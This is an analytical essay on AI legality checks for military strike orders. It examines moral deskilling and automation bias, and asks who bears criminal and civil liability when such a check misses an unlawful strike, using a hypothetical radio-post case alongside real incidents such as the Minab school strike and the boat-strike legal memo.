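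Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) combines Vallor's argument with Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three processes: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. Güneysu expects soldiers to treat a successful AI as an authority whose recommendations need no further justification. Routine then leaves them few occasions to ask moral questions, and turning people into data makes them easier to kill. Over time, soldiers make less effort and lose the habits that military ethics depends on.

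Güneysu sees early signs of this in Gaza, citing reports that Israeli soldiers ridiculed dead and bereaved civilians during a campaign that used AI to generate targets. This is weak evidence of deskilling because it doesn't include measurements of soldiers' moral judgment before and after the systems arrived. Güneysu also mentions other possible causes, including the military's culture and its rules of engagement, and says further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

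Güneysu reports that Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled" rather than deskilled, and that Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction of deskilling speculative. Güneysu replies that there is good evidence of deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, so we should expect it in armed forces too. That evidence is a reason to look for deskilling among officers, but it doesn't show that they are losing moral judgment. Vallor herself says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and nobody appears to have answered that question for legality checks.

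### A measured loss in medicine

Some of the best direct evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

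The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This differs from automation bias because the doctors had no AI to rely on in these procedures. Officers could be in the same position when a legality check is unavailable, for instance because their unit has lost its data link. Suppose their unaided detection rate fell by the same proportion as the doctors', about 21%. An original rate of 60% would drop to about 47%, so without the check they would miss about 53 of every 100 unlawful orders instead of 40.

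The researchers did not assign AI to doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients. The study also covered only one country, and each period lasted only three months. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just made less effort. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Effort might return quickly once doctors knew they were on their own, but lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Finding a growth on a video is also a visual task these doctors perform all the time, while judging an order's legality depends on facts that may not be on any screen. The study is a good reason to test officers without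 the check, but the 21% figure is a poor guide to how much worse they would perform.

### Unaided soldiers, and checks that explain

Arguments about deskilling can make unaided human judgment sound better than it is. The soldiers who massacred civilians at My Lai had no AI to rely on. Arkin and colleagues based one of their test scenarios on video footage of an Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who had a roadside bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and was then told to kill the wounded man, which the researchers describe as a likely breach of ethical battlefield conduct. Whoever gave that instruction had every opportunity to exercise the moral judgment that Vallor values.

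Vallor accepts that any reduction in civilian casualties has to count in favour of automated weapons, and suggests restricting automation to cases where human judgment consistently fails with intolerable results. In other cases, she would use AI to show soldiers the morally important features of a situation or to give them feedback on their decisions.

A check that gives reasons might therefore improve officers' judgment. Instead of only showing a red light, for example, it could point out that the order doesn't mention whether anyone survived the first strike, and that the law protects shipwrecked people. An officer who reads this may remember to ask about survivors next time, even without the software. Arkin's adviser already works somewhat like this, since it explains each violation and can show the relevant law.

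A legality check could also present questions without offering a conclusion. Probasco and Jang mention REASON, an American intelligence research project that prompts analysts to look for specific evidence or consider alternative explanations. An officer who has to answer a question such as how many people are in a building still practises the skill that Vallor wants to preserve.

There is little evidence yet that any of this teaches soldiers to apply the law. In 2009 Arkin and colleagues were still running experiments to test whether people using the adviser would follow the law more closely than others. An explanation could also make officers more dependent if they read it instead of thinking about the order. They seem more likely to learn from it if they have to give their own answer first. Developers may have little reason to build that in, because officers will find it slower. Vallor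 (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, warns that market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcomes.

### Matching the setting to the order

Advice is the best setting for orders that depend on difficult judgments, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The officer still makes the decision and gets practice at judging such cases. But someone has to ask for the advice. Careless officers need it most and are the least likely to ask, so advice alone will probably help them less than it helps careful officers.

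A warning reaches officers who would never have asked for advice. The main danger is that they treat the absence of a warning as permission to stop reading orders carefully. A force could reduce this danger by making officers record their own view before they see the result. It could also require a written reason for each override and send it to someone outside the chain of command. If overriding a warning takes too much paperwork, officers may start refusing lawful orders to avoid it.

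Blocking depends least on officers' care, so the case for it is strongest where that care is likely to fail, such as with an exhausted crew deciding in seconds. Its drawback is that it also stops lawful attacks. In the earlier illustration, a block would stop five of the ten unlawful orders, but also about 50 lawful ones, some of which might be urgent. If the check only warned officers, and they overrode 40% of the correct warnings, it would stop three unlawful orders.

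A block limited to protected signs, as Galliott and Scholz propose, could have far fewer false alarms. If it caught only two of the ten unlawful orders but wrongly stopped just one lawful order in 1,000, commanders would find it much easier to accept.

However, even a small drop in officers' care can outweigh the benefit of such a narrow block. If they caught 60% of unlawful orders before, the break-even formula shows that the block does more harm than good once they catch less than 50% of those it doesn't stop. Officers who believed the weapon "won't hit anything illegal" could easily become that much less careful. They need to know exactly which signs the weapon detects, and that it will carry out any other unlawful attack they order.

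## Settling who answers for an unlawful order the check missed

Suppose that, in a war between two states, a brigade commander orders a night strike on a building where the enemy has a radio post. About 40 displaced people are sleeping in the basement. A surveillance report from that afternoon mentions them, but the order doesn't. The legality check gives the order a risk score of 62 out of 100 because the building is in a residential district. The check only warns at 70 or above, so the captain who controls the launch sees no warning. Nobody calls the brigade's lawyer. The missile kills 31 of the people in the basement and destroys a radio, which the enemy replaces the next day.

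Killing 31 civilians to silence one radio for a day is clearly excessive, so the attack was unlawful. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone committed a crime, because criminal liability depends on what each person knew and intended. A clean result from the check has no legal authority, but it can affect the judgment of what someone knew or intended.

### The commander who gave the order

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the commander knew, and surveillance reports matter more to that proof than the AI software does.

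| What the commander knew | Likely position under the Rome Statute | Effect of the clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report and left the people out of the order | Probably guilty | Almost none |
| Had the report but didn't read it | Probably not guilty of this crime | Makes the ignorance more believable |
| Had no report, and reasonable checks would have found nobody | Not guilty, and the attack may have been lawful | Little, because the defence is already strong |

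A commander who read the report usually cannot escape liability by saying that the clean result convinced them the strike was lawful, because a mistake about the law is generally no defence. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required knowledge.

Excessive harm is harder to settle because it involves a judgment as well as a fact. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime appears to require that the commander personally judged the harm to be clearly excessive. A clean result from the check might then be some evidence that the commander honestly thought the harm acceptable. But here the software had no information about the 40 people in the basement. A commander who knew about them and left them out can't plausibly treat the result as an opinion on whether killing them was acceptable.

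The clean result helps a commander more if they didn't read the report. They can say they assumed the software would pick up anyone living there, which sounds less evasive than saying, without a check, "I didn't think to ask about civilians." If the judges believe this, the commander isn't guilty of this crime. The commander still broke the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, because reading a report from their own unit was feasible.

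Courts disagree about how much a commander must know to be guilty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required more. National law can cover some of the conduct that international law doesn't. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty and manslaughter through culpable negligence. Many courts also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as the same as knowing it, so a commander who left the report unopened for fear of what was in it shouldn't benefit from the check's clean result.

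### Treating software as a subordinate

The "should have known" standard belongs to command responsibility for subordinates' crimes, so it doesn't cover the commander's own order. If the captain had read the report and the commander hadn't, the captain would be committing a crime, and a court could ask whether the commander should have known about it.

A clean result gives the commander only a weak reason not to examine an order. In the earlier illustration, it lowered the chance that an order was unlawful from 1% to about 0.5%, and a commander who knew this would have little basis for asking fewer questions. If the force had told the commander that the check caught nearly everything, the commander's reliance on it would be easier to excuse, and the people who made that claim would bear more responsibility.

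If neither officer read the report, command responsibility doesn't arise, because no subordinate committed a crime. The commander is in a better legal position than if the captain had known. This oddity exists without AI, but a clean result from the AI check makes it more likely to matter, because it gives both officers the same reason not to read the report.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt command responsibility so that it covers AI used to select targets. They would treat such systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders have three duties towards human subordinates, and the proposal changes each of them:

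- Training becomes designing and testing the system so that it complies with the law.
- Preventing crimes becomes monitoring the system and being able to override or stop it.
- Discipline falls on the people responsible, because punishing software makes no sense.

They also stress that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not unreasonably rely on a subordinate's assurances. So in the radio post case, the commander couldn't just point to a clean result if the report had gone unread.

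The proposal fits a system like Lavender, which proposed targets, better than it fits a legality check. A check that fails to warn resembles a staff officer who gives bad advice, and commanders aren't criminally liable for that advice. Judges would also have to stretch Article 28 of the treaty a long way, because it covers crimes by a commander's forces and software can't form the intent needed to commit a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent.

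The law professor Chris Jenks, by contrast, worries that command responsibility may already be unfair to commanders who use AI. He points out in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that the doctrine rests on what a commander could reasonably foresee. A weapon might update its list of targets after lawyers have reviewed it, or an enemy might trick it into learning the wrong thing. Other people also decide how much risk the system should tolerate before the commander receives it. In the radio post case, someone set the threshold at 70, and the commander may not know about it.

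Jenks imagines a human pilot and an AI-enabled weapon that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. Their commander learns of both errors and sends them out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. By then the errors are foreseeable, whether a person or a machine makes them. Likewise, a commander who knows that the check missed civilians in a basement last week has less excuse if it makes the same mistake again.

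His worry is weaker for a legality check that doesn't change between updates and has a known miss rate, because the commander can predict that it will miss some unlawful orders, though not which ones. The worry is stronger if the supplier changes the model every month and nobody tells the brigade.

American practice may be more lenient toward commanders than the Rome Statute. At the 1971 court martial of Captain Ernest Medina, Calley's company commander, the judge told the panel that Medina was responsible for his men's killings only if he actually knew of them. The panel acquitted him. Under that standard, anything that makes a commander's ignorance more believable greatly helps the defence.

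### The captain who obeyed

The captain didn't know there were people in the basement and so lacked the knowledge that the crime requires. The captain therefore doesn't need to argue that they were following orders.

The answer might change if the captain saw washing lines and children's bicycles on the drone's video. The captain could say that the check found nothing, but would have had information that the check lacked.

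It is harder to say whether a clean result makes an order look less manifestly unlawful. The ordinary-sense test depends on the circumstances, which include the clean result. The result makes no difference for an order to shoot infants, because anyone of ordinary sense would know the order was unlawful whatever the software reported. It also makes little difference to the order in this case, which looked ordinary on paper.

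The difficult cases are orders that are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. Suppose an order describes a building as a disused clinic, but the captain can see a faded red crescent on the roof. An ordinary person might hesitate to carry out that order if there were no AI check, but might go ahead if a check had not flagged it.

Courts should give the clean result little weight here. Otherwise software that never flagged anything would make every order look less unlawful, giving soldiers a stronger defence than a reliable check would. But ignoring what the force had taught the captain would be harsh. If instructors said that the check reliably spots protected buildings, a court might reduce the sentence and ask who approved the training.

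A clean result can also count against a captain who refuses. Orders are already presumed lawful, and a prosecutor could cite the result as further evidence that the refusal was unreasonable. In an American court martial, the judge still decides whether the order was lawful. But few captains will want to risk an unfavorable ruling, so the clean result may discourage refusals without changing the law.

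### The lawyer nobody called

The brigade's legal adviser faces the least risk of criminal liability, having neither known about the strike nor contributed to it. The state must make legal advisers available, but no rule makes an adviser criminally liable for failing to give advice that nobody requested.

Lawyers can be held responsible for what they write. In 1948, an American tribunal convicted Rudolf Lehmann, who headed the legal department of the German armed forces' high command, for his part in drafting criminal orders. An inquiry could also examine the work of a lawyer who helped write the check's rules or signed a procedure allowing a clean result to replace legal review. A bad procedure alone would fall far short of a crime, but it could be professional negligence.

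If the lawyer noticed that calls had stopped after the check arrived and said nothing, that is a failure too. Most of the responsibility for leaving the lawyer out lies with whoever made the call optional, which could be the commander or the headquarters that wrote the procedure. (Whether an officer can defend themselves by pointing to advice from a lawyer, or from software, is a separate matter.)

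### The developer who set the threshold

Suppose the developer originally set the check to warn at 50. In tests on 1,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, it flagged seven of the unlawful ones and about 150 lawful ones. Commanders complained about the false alarms, so the developer raised the threshold to 70. This cut the false alarms to about 50, but the check then flagged only five of the unlawful orders. At the old setting, the strike on the radio post would have triggered a warning.

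The developer knew that the new setting would let about two more unlawful orders in every thousand through without a flag, but didn't know that this strike or any other particular crime would be among them. Every threshold misses some unlawful orders, and if that were enough for guilt, nobody could safely build a check. The developer also had a decent reason for the change, because about 100 fewer lawful orders would raise an alarm.

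Scharf and Bazzy would spread liability much further, describing developers, operators and procurement officers as de facto commanders because each controls part of what the system does. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a commander have effective control over forces, because a developer has no power to stop the strike or punish anyone for it.

Scharf and Bazzy's other route is accessory liability. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped supply the weapons but hadn't carried out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to a risky AI system could be accessories in a similar way, with the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator". They think this would also remove the incentive to stay ignorant about how a system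 works.

The comparison leaves out an important difference in intent. Katanga contributed to a group that he knew intended to commit crimes, while an army that buys software to catch unlawful orders normally has no such intention. Accessory liability would make sense for a developer who knew that a unit was using the check to make planned massacres look lawful on record, but not for one who chose a defensible threshold for flagging orders.

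Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of intent, knowledge or even carelessness. Supporters of a stricter approach rely on the Yugoslav tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, whose broadest form holds members of a group responsible for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this form required the crimes to be foreseeable, and that Cambodia's war crimes court refused to apply it.

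Jenks's Lieber Institute essay describes a more promising idea, procurement or acquisition accountability, a term he credits to Geoffrey Corn. The people who test and evaluate a system would be liable if they knew or should have known of a dangerous flaw and could have fixed it. In the radio post case, the focus would be on whoever approved the threshold of 70. If army officials saw the test results and asked for fewer warnings, they chose the trade-off, and the engineer only changed the number. If the developer hid the results from them, the developer is much more to blame.

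Civil claims would probably fail in American courts. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Claims arising from combat face a further barrier. After the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives and others sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's air-defence system. An appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), largely because American law bars suits over combat activities.

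### What companies owe under the law of armed conflict

The International Committee of the Red Cross says companies and their staff must respect the law of armed conflict when their activities are closely linked to a conflict. Staff can face prosecution for their part in war crimes. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so prosecutors there would have to charge executives or engineers rather than the company.

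The businesspeople whom courts have convicted knew a great deal about what their customers were doing. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying poison gas that he knew the SS was using to kill people in concentration camps. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. These cases establish that suppliers may not knowingly help commit crimes, but not that they must examine every order that passes through a customer's software. A company usually couldn't do that on a classified network anyway.

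A contract can add duties that the law doesn't impose, which was the central issue in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the department said it would phase Claude out, according to MyJoyOnline. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

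A supplier that accepts the words "any lawful purpose" agrees that the government will decide in the first instance whether each use is lawful, and will answer for it. Anthropic kept some of that judgment through its exclusions, but only over two broad categories. Neither side's position would have made Anthropic responsible for reviewing a strike that a human officer had approved, such as the one on the radio post.

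The dispute also suggests how the department might react to a commercial legality check that blocks attacks. If a supplier wrote the rules and the check stopped a weapon from firing, officials could describe this as the same kind of veto. Officials would have less reason to object if the force's own lawyers wrote the rules and the force controlled the threshold. That arrangement would also make it harder to blame the supplier for an unlawful order the check missed.

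### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer knew about the people in the basement, and the state can't escape responsibility by saying its software missed them.

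Compensation can be hard to get. After the Vincennes case failed in the American courts, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The settlement took eight years and a case between the two governments at the International Court of Justice. Taxpayers also fund the compensation, so it does little to change the behaviour of whoever chose the threshold or left the report unread.

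### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In the version of the case where neither officer read the report, 31 people are dead and no one may have committed a crime. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced for AI in 2004. People normally blame a machine's operator or manufacturer for what it does because they control it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither can fully predict its behaviour, so holding them responsible becomes unjust.

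Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer couldn't have predicted it, the commander didn't order it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

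His argument is weaker for a legality check, because people still give the order and approve the launch. Jenks also points out that human mistakes leave gaps in responsibility. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen an error, the law usually holds nobody criminally liable, and he asks why AI should be different. One answer is that the force chose to field this check after seeing how often it failed. Nobody could have predicted the miss on the radio post, but the force could expect from the test results that the check would miss about half of all unlawful orders, and whoever accepted that rate can be asked why.

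Madeleine Clare Elish predicts the opposite error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. She likens the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed operator error. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean the valve was closed. The light going out showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. An officer who takes a clean result as proof the order is lawful makes the same mistake.

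In the radio post case, the captain is the obvious crumple zone. They pressed the button, their name is in the log, and under the regulations a human makes the final decision. They also knew less than almost anyone else involved. MyJoyOnline quotes Palantir, which supplies Maven, as similarly saying there is "always a human that makes the ultimate decision". That may be true, but it does little to identify who could have prevented the error.

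The two errors can happen together. A court might find nobody guilty while the army quietly ends the captain's career.

### How observers divide the blame

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) tested Sparrow's surrender example on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who used it. This supports the worry that people will shift blame to the machine, which can't be punished.

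People assign blame differently when a human and a computer share control. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars with shared control. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that one. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more, which is closer to Elish's prediction. A missed unlawful order also usually involves two mistakes, since the software doesn't flag the order and the officer doesn't catch the problem.

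The closest comparison of a clean result with a flag comes from a study of medical liability, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Slightly more than half sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about half did when an AI had also missed the bleed. The share rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. If military panels think the same way, a clean result will protect an officer only a little, but overriding a flag will badly hurt their defense. Officers who expect this may stop every flagged order to protect themselves.

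A clean result could reduce the blame on an officer more if it looks like official approval than if it looks like a software reading. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) described a drone strike, authorised by military lawyers and commanders, that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot less for launching the strike than for cancelling it, apparently because the pilot had the backing of the chain of command, but they didn't extend this excuse to AI in the same way.

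Participants in these studies also blame developers. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people on harm caused by AI. When participants saw the system as more harmful or unfair, they blamed its designers and users more, but their blame of the AI hardly changed. Whether the system could explain its decisions made no difference to how much they blamed anyone.

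All of these participants judged short written stories, and most were members of the public. A court martial panel consists of service members who hear evidence for days and receive instructions on the law. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how newspapers and politicians would react than to how a panel would decide.

### The school in Minab

The closest real case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) puts it at 175 or more. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible.

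The basic error is well documented and has little to do with AI. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to preliminary findings cited by Defense One (2026), but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. An analyst noticed it in 2019, but The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says nobody involved in the targeting saw the note, because the systems didn't communicate with each other.

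The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account, in which reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a September Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures.

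These accounts can both be right. People left the wrong entry in the database, and others may then have expected software to catch it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's work, says that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it didn't. If that is accurate, it is an omission error very like the one a legality check could cause. The staff were apparently relying on Maven for a warning, but Palantir, its supplier, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

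No public account establishes that Maven or Claude selected the school. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Times says Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. The old database entry would have been enough to put the site on a list.

Erfan also reports that Hegseth had ordered cuts to the offices for preventing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike. So the people who approved the target might be a crumple zone, blamed for decisions made much higher up. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

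After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. This brings the platform closer to having a legality check. Staff can now more reasonably expect a warning, so Palantir will find it harder to deny responsibility again if the new function misses something.

Anyone who honestly believed the building was military probably lacked the intent the Rome Statute requires, and the United States hasn't joined the statute anyway. Erfan says the UN considers the strike likely to meet the definition of a war crime. But a conviction would probably require either evidence that someone knew or ignored an obvious risk, or a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient intent.

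A general from outside the chain of command led the investigation, according to Lawfare. The findings reached Central Command in April, and an official blamed the delay since then on failures going back years, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

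None of these reports names anyone the military has charged or disciplined. In 2015, American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted none, on the grounds that the attack was a mistake. The investigation took about six months, and the Pentagon published a redacted version of the report.

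## Preventing a clean result from becoming legal cover

In the radio post case, a clean result gave little legal protection to a commander who had read the report about the people in the basement. That commander could still deliberately leave those people out of the order, run the check, and show investigators the clean result when they ask why the strike went ahead. Officials have used lawyers' opinions in a similar way for decades, and the rules on when an opinion protects them are a useful guide to how much protection software should give.

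### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" to describe how people distance themselves from a suspect act by attributing it to a process or an algorithm. They compare this to money laundering, in which criminals make illegal cash look legitimate by mixing it with a business's ordinary income.

In the main example, the head of a university department wants to drop a subject. She could do it alone, but to avoid angering its teachers, she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided.

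Rubel and colleagues set five conditions, all of which must be true. The commander who leaves out the people in the basement meets every one:

| Condition | The commander |
|---|---|
| The person is morally responsible for some matter | Is responsible for the strike |
| They give something else a part in causing the outcome | Runs the order through the check, and the launch goes ahead partly because no warning appears |
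| They attribute a morally relevant quality to it, such as neutrality or reliability | Tells investigators that software reviewed the order against the law |
| This obscures how much they caused themselves | Draws attention away from who decided what to enter |
| As a result, they don't properly account for what happened | Talks about the software instead of explaining why they struck a building full of people |

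An honest commander can easily meet the first three conditions, and perhaps the fourth, so the last one distinguishes honest use from laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine another department head who also knows how the committee will vote, but appoints it because she believes the department should govern itself. She has hidden nothing her colleagues are entitled to know. Similarly, a commander who enters everything they know, expects a clean result and gets one has not laundered anything, provided they can still explain why they thought the attack was lawful.

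Laundering can be unintentional. Facebook's automated advertising system once let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater", and the company responded that it had never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering even if Facebook was merely negligent, because its response drew attention to the algorithm and away from its decision to run the system with so little supervision. A headquarters that chose the software and its settings may be doing the same thing if it responds to a bad strike by saying "the software didn't flag it".

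A commander can use the AI check to avoid explaining a strike even when the strike was lawful. An inquiry could therefore begin by asking the commander to justify the order without mentioning the check. An honest commander should be able to do this. Investigators also need records to compare the answer with, because a dishonest commander can invent one.

### When legal advice protects the person who asked for it

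Defendants in American courts can cite a lawyer's advice in their defense, but generally only if they asked for it before acting, gave the lawyer all the important facts, and followed the advice in good faith. Even then, the advice mostly serves as evidence that they didn't mean to break the law, so it helps only if the crime requires that kind of intent.

Advice from the government itself gives stronger protection. The doctrine of entrapment by estoppel bars a government from punishing people for doing what it told them was legal. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the chairman of a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned their convictions.

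The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch, issued two memos on CIA interrogation in August 2002. Under the first, physical pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The second approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, for use on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. The department withdrew the first memo in 2004.

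John Rizzo, a former CIA general counsel, called this kind of advice a "golden shield", according to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. The advice did protect people who relied on it. Eric Holder, who became attorney general in 2009, had agreed at his confirmation hearing that waterboarding was unlawful, but he promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the scope of the office's guidance. Executive Functions gives a practical reason for this restraint, in addition to the estoppel doctrine. If each administration prosecuted people who had relied on the last one's opinions, officials would have less reason to ask for legal advice.

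Congress took a narrower approach in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. It gave a defence to Americans who had used officially authorised practices to detain or interrogate suspected foreign terrorists. They had to show that they didn't know the practices were unlawful and that a person of ordinary sense and understanding wouldn't have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor in applying that test, but not the only one. In 2006 Congress extended the defence back to September 2001.

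This is close to the test used to convict Calley, and a better model for a legality check than the golden shield. A court can weigh the advice in the defendant's favor but still find that anyone of ordinary sense would have known the conduct was unlawful.

### The boat-strike memo

The Office of Legal Counsel has also written a classified memo on the boat strikes, which had killed 234 people by late September 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The memo reportedly concludes that the troops involved would not face future prosecution (Washington Examiner, *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*). The Intercept (2025) reported the memo's theory that the drugs are lawful military targets because they fund cartels with which the administration says it is at war.

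The dates matter a great deal. Judge Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in a lawsuit seeking the memo's release, gives this sequence:

- On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against designated criminal groups.
- On 5 August Hegseth issued the order to carry out strikes.
- On 2 September the strikes began.
- On 5 September the Office of Legal Counsel issued the memo.

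The people who killed the two survivors on 2 September therefore can't have relied on the finished memo. The administration had reportedly asked for the opinion in July, so they may have seen a draft or heard what it would conclude. A court would need to know what each of them had seen or heard before acting.

Few of the troops can have read the opinion since. The Pentagon's general counsel told the court that only senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers had access to the department's copy. A drone operator presumably has only a superior's word that a favourable opinion exists, and relying on that word looks more like obeying an order than taking legal advice.

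One critic told The Independent that the memo would protect troops only during the current administration, because a later Office of Legal Counsel or a judge could find the strikes illegal. Executive Functions accepts that the next administration might break with custom and investigate, but expects that convicting anyone who relied on the memo would still be difficult. That prediction seems more plausible for most of the strikes, since estoppel depends on what a person could reasonably believe at the time. It is less plausible for an attack on shipwrecked people, which the Pentagon's manual treats as clearly illegal. Estoppel also binds only American courts.

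The promise of immunity seems to have worried some of the people it was meant to reassure. Frank Rosenblatt, whose organisation runs a free legal advice line for troops, told The Hill in *Fears grow inside military over illegal orders after follow-up boat strike* that nobody had offered immunity in Iraq or Afghanistan, and that hearing about it now made people ask what they might have to do. A clean result wouldn't make anyone wary, because officers would see one on almost every routine order.

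### Whether software could give the same protection

Entrapment by estoppel requires an official with authority over the question to tell someone that their conduct is legal. The absence of a flag is not such a statement. GenAI.mil's chatbot replied that the second boat strike was unlawful, and a chatbot might similarly reply that an order is lawful, but nobody has authorised a chatbot to interpret the law on the government's behalf.

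A force could supply the missing authority by issuing a regulation that lets officers treat an unflagged order as legally reviewed. An officer who followed the regulation would be relying on the official who signed it, and a court might well protect that officer, which would be understandable. But the regulation would also give legal cover to every unlawful order the software missed, even though no lawyer had read those orders. A force's regulations should instead state that a clean result is not legal advice and authorises nothing.

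The ordinary rules on advice from a lawyer fit software badly too. They assume the adviser had all the important facts, but an AI check may have only what someone typed in. They also assume there is advice to examine. A group of retired military lawyers published in Just Security a model of the legal review a commander should have received before the first boat strike. They hoped readers would ask whether real operations had comparable analysis behind them, but a clean result contains no reasoning to compare with the model.

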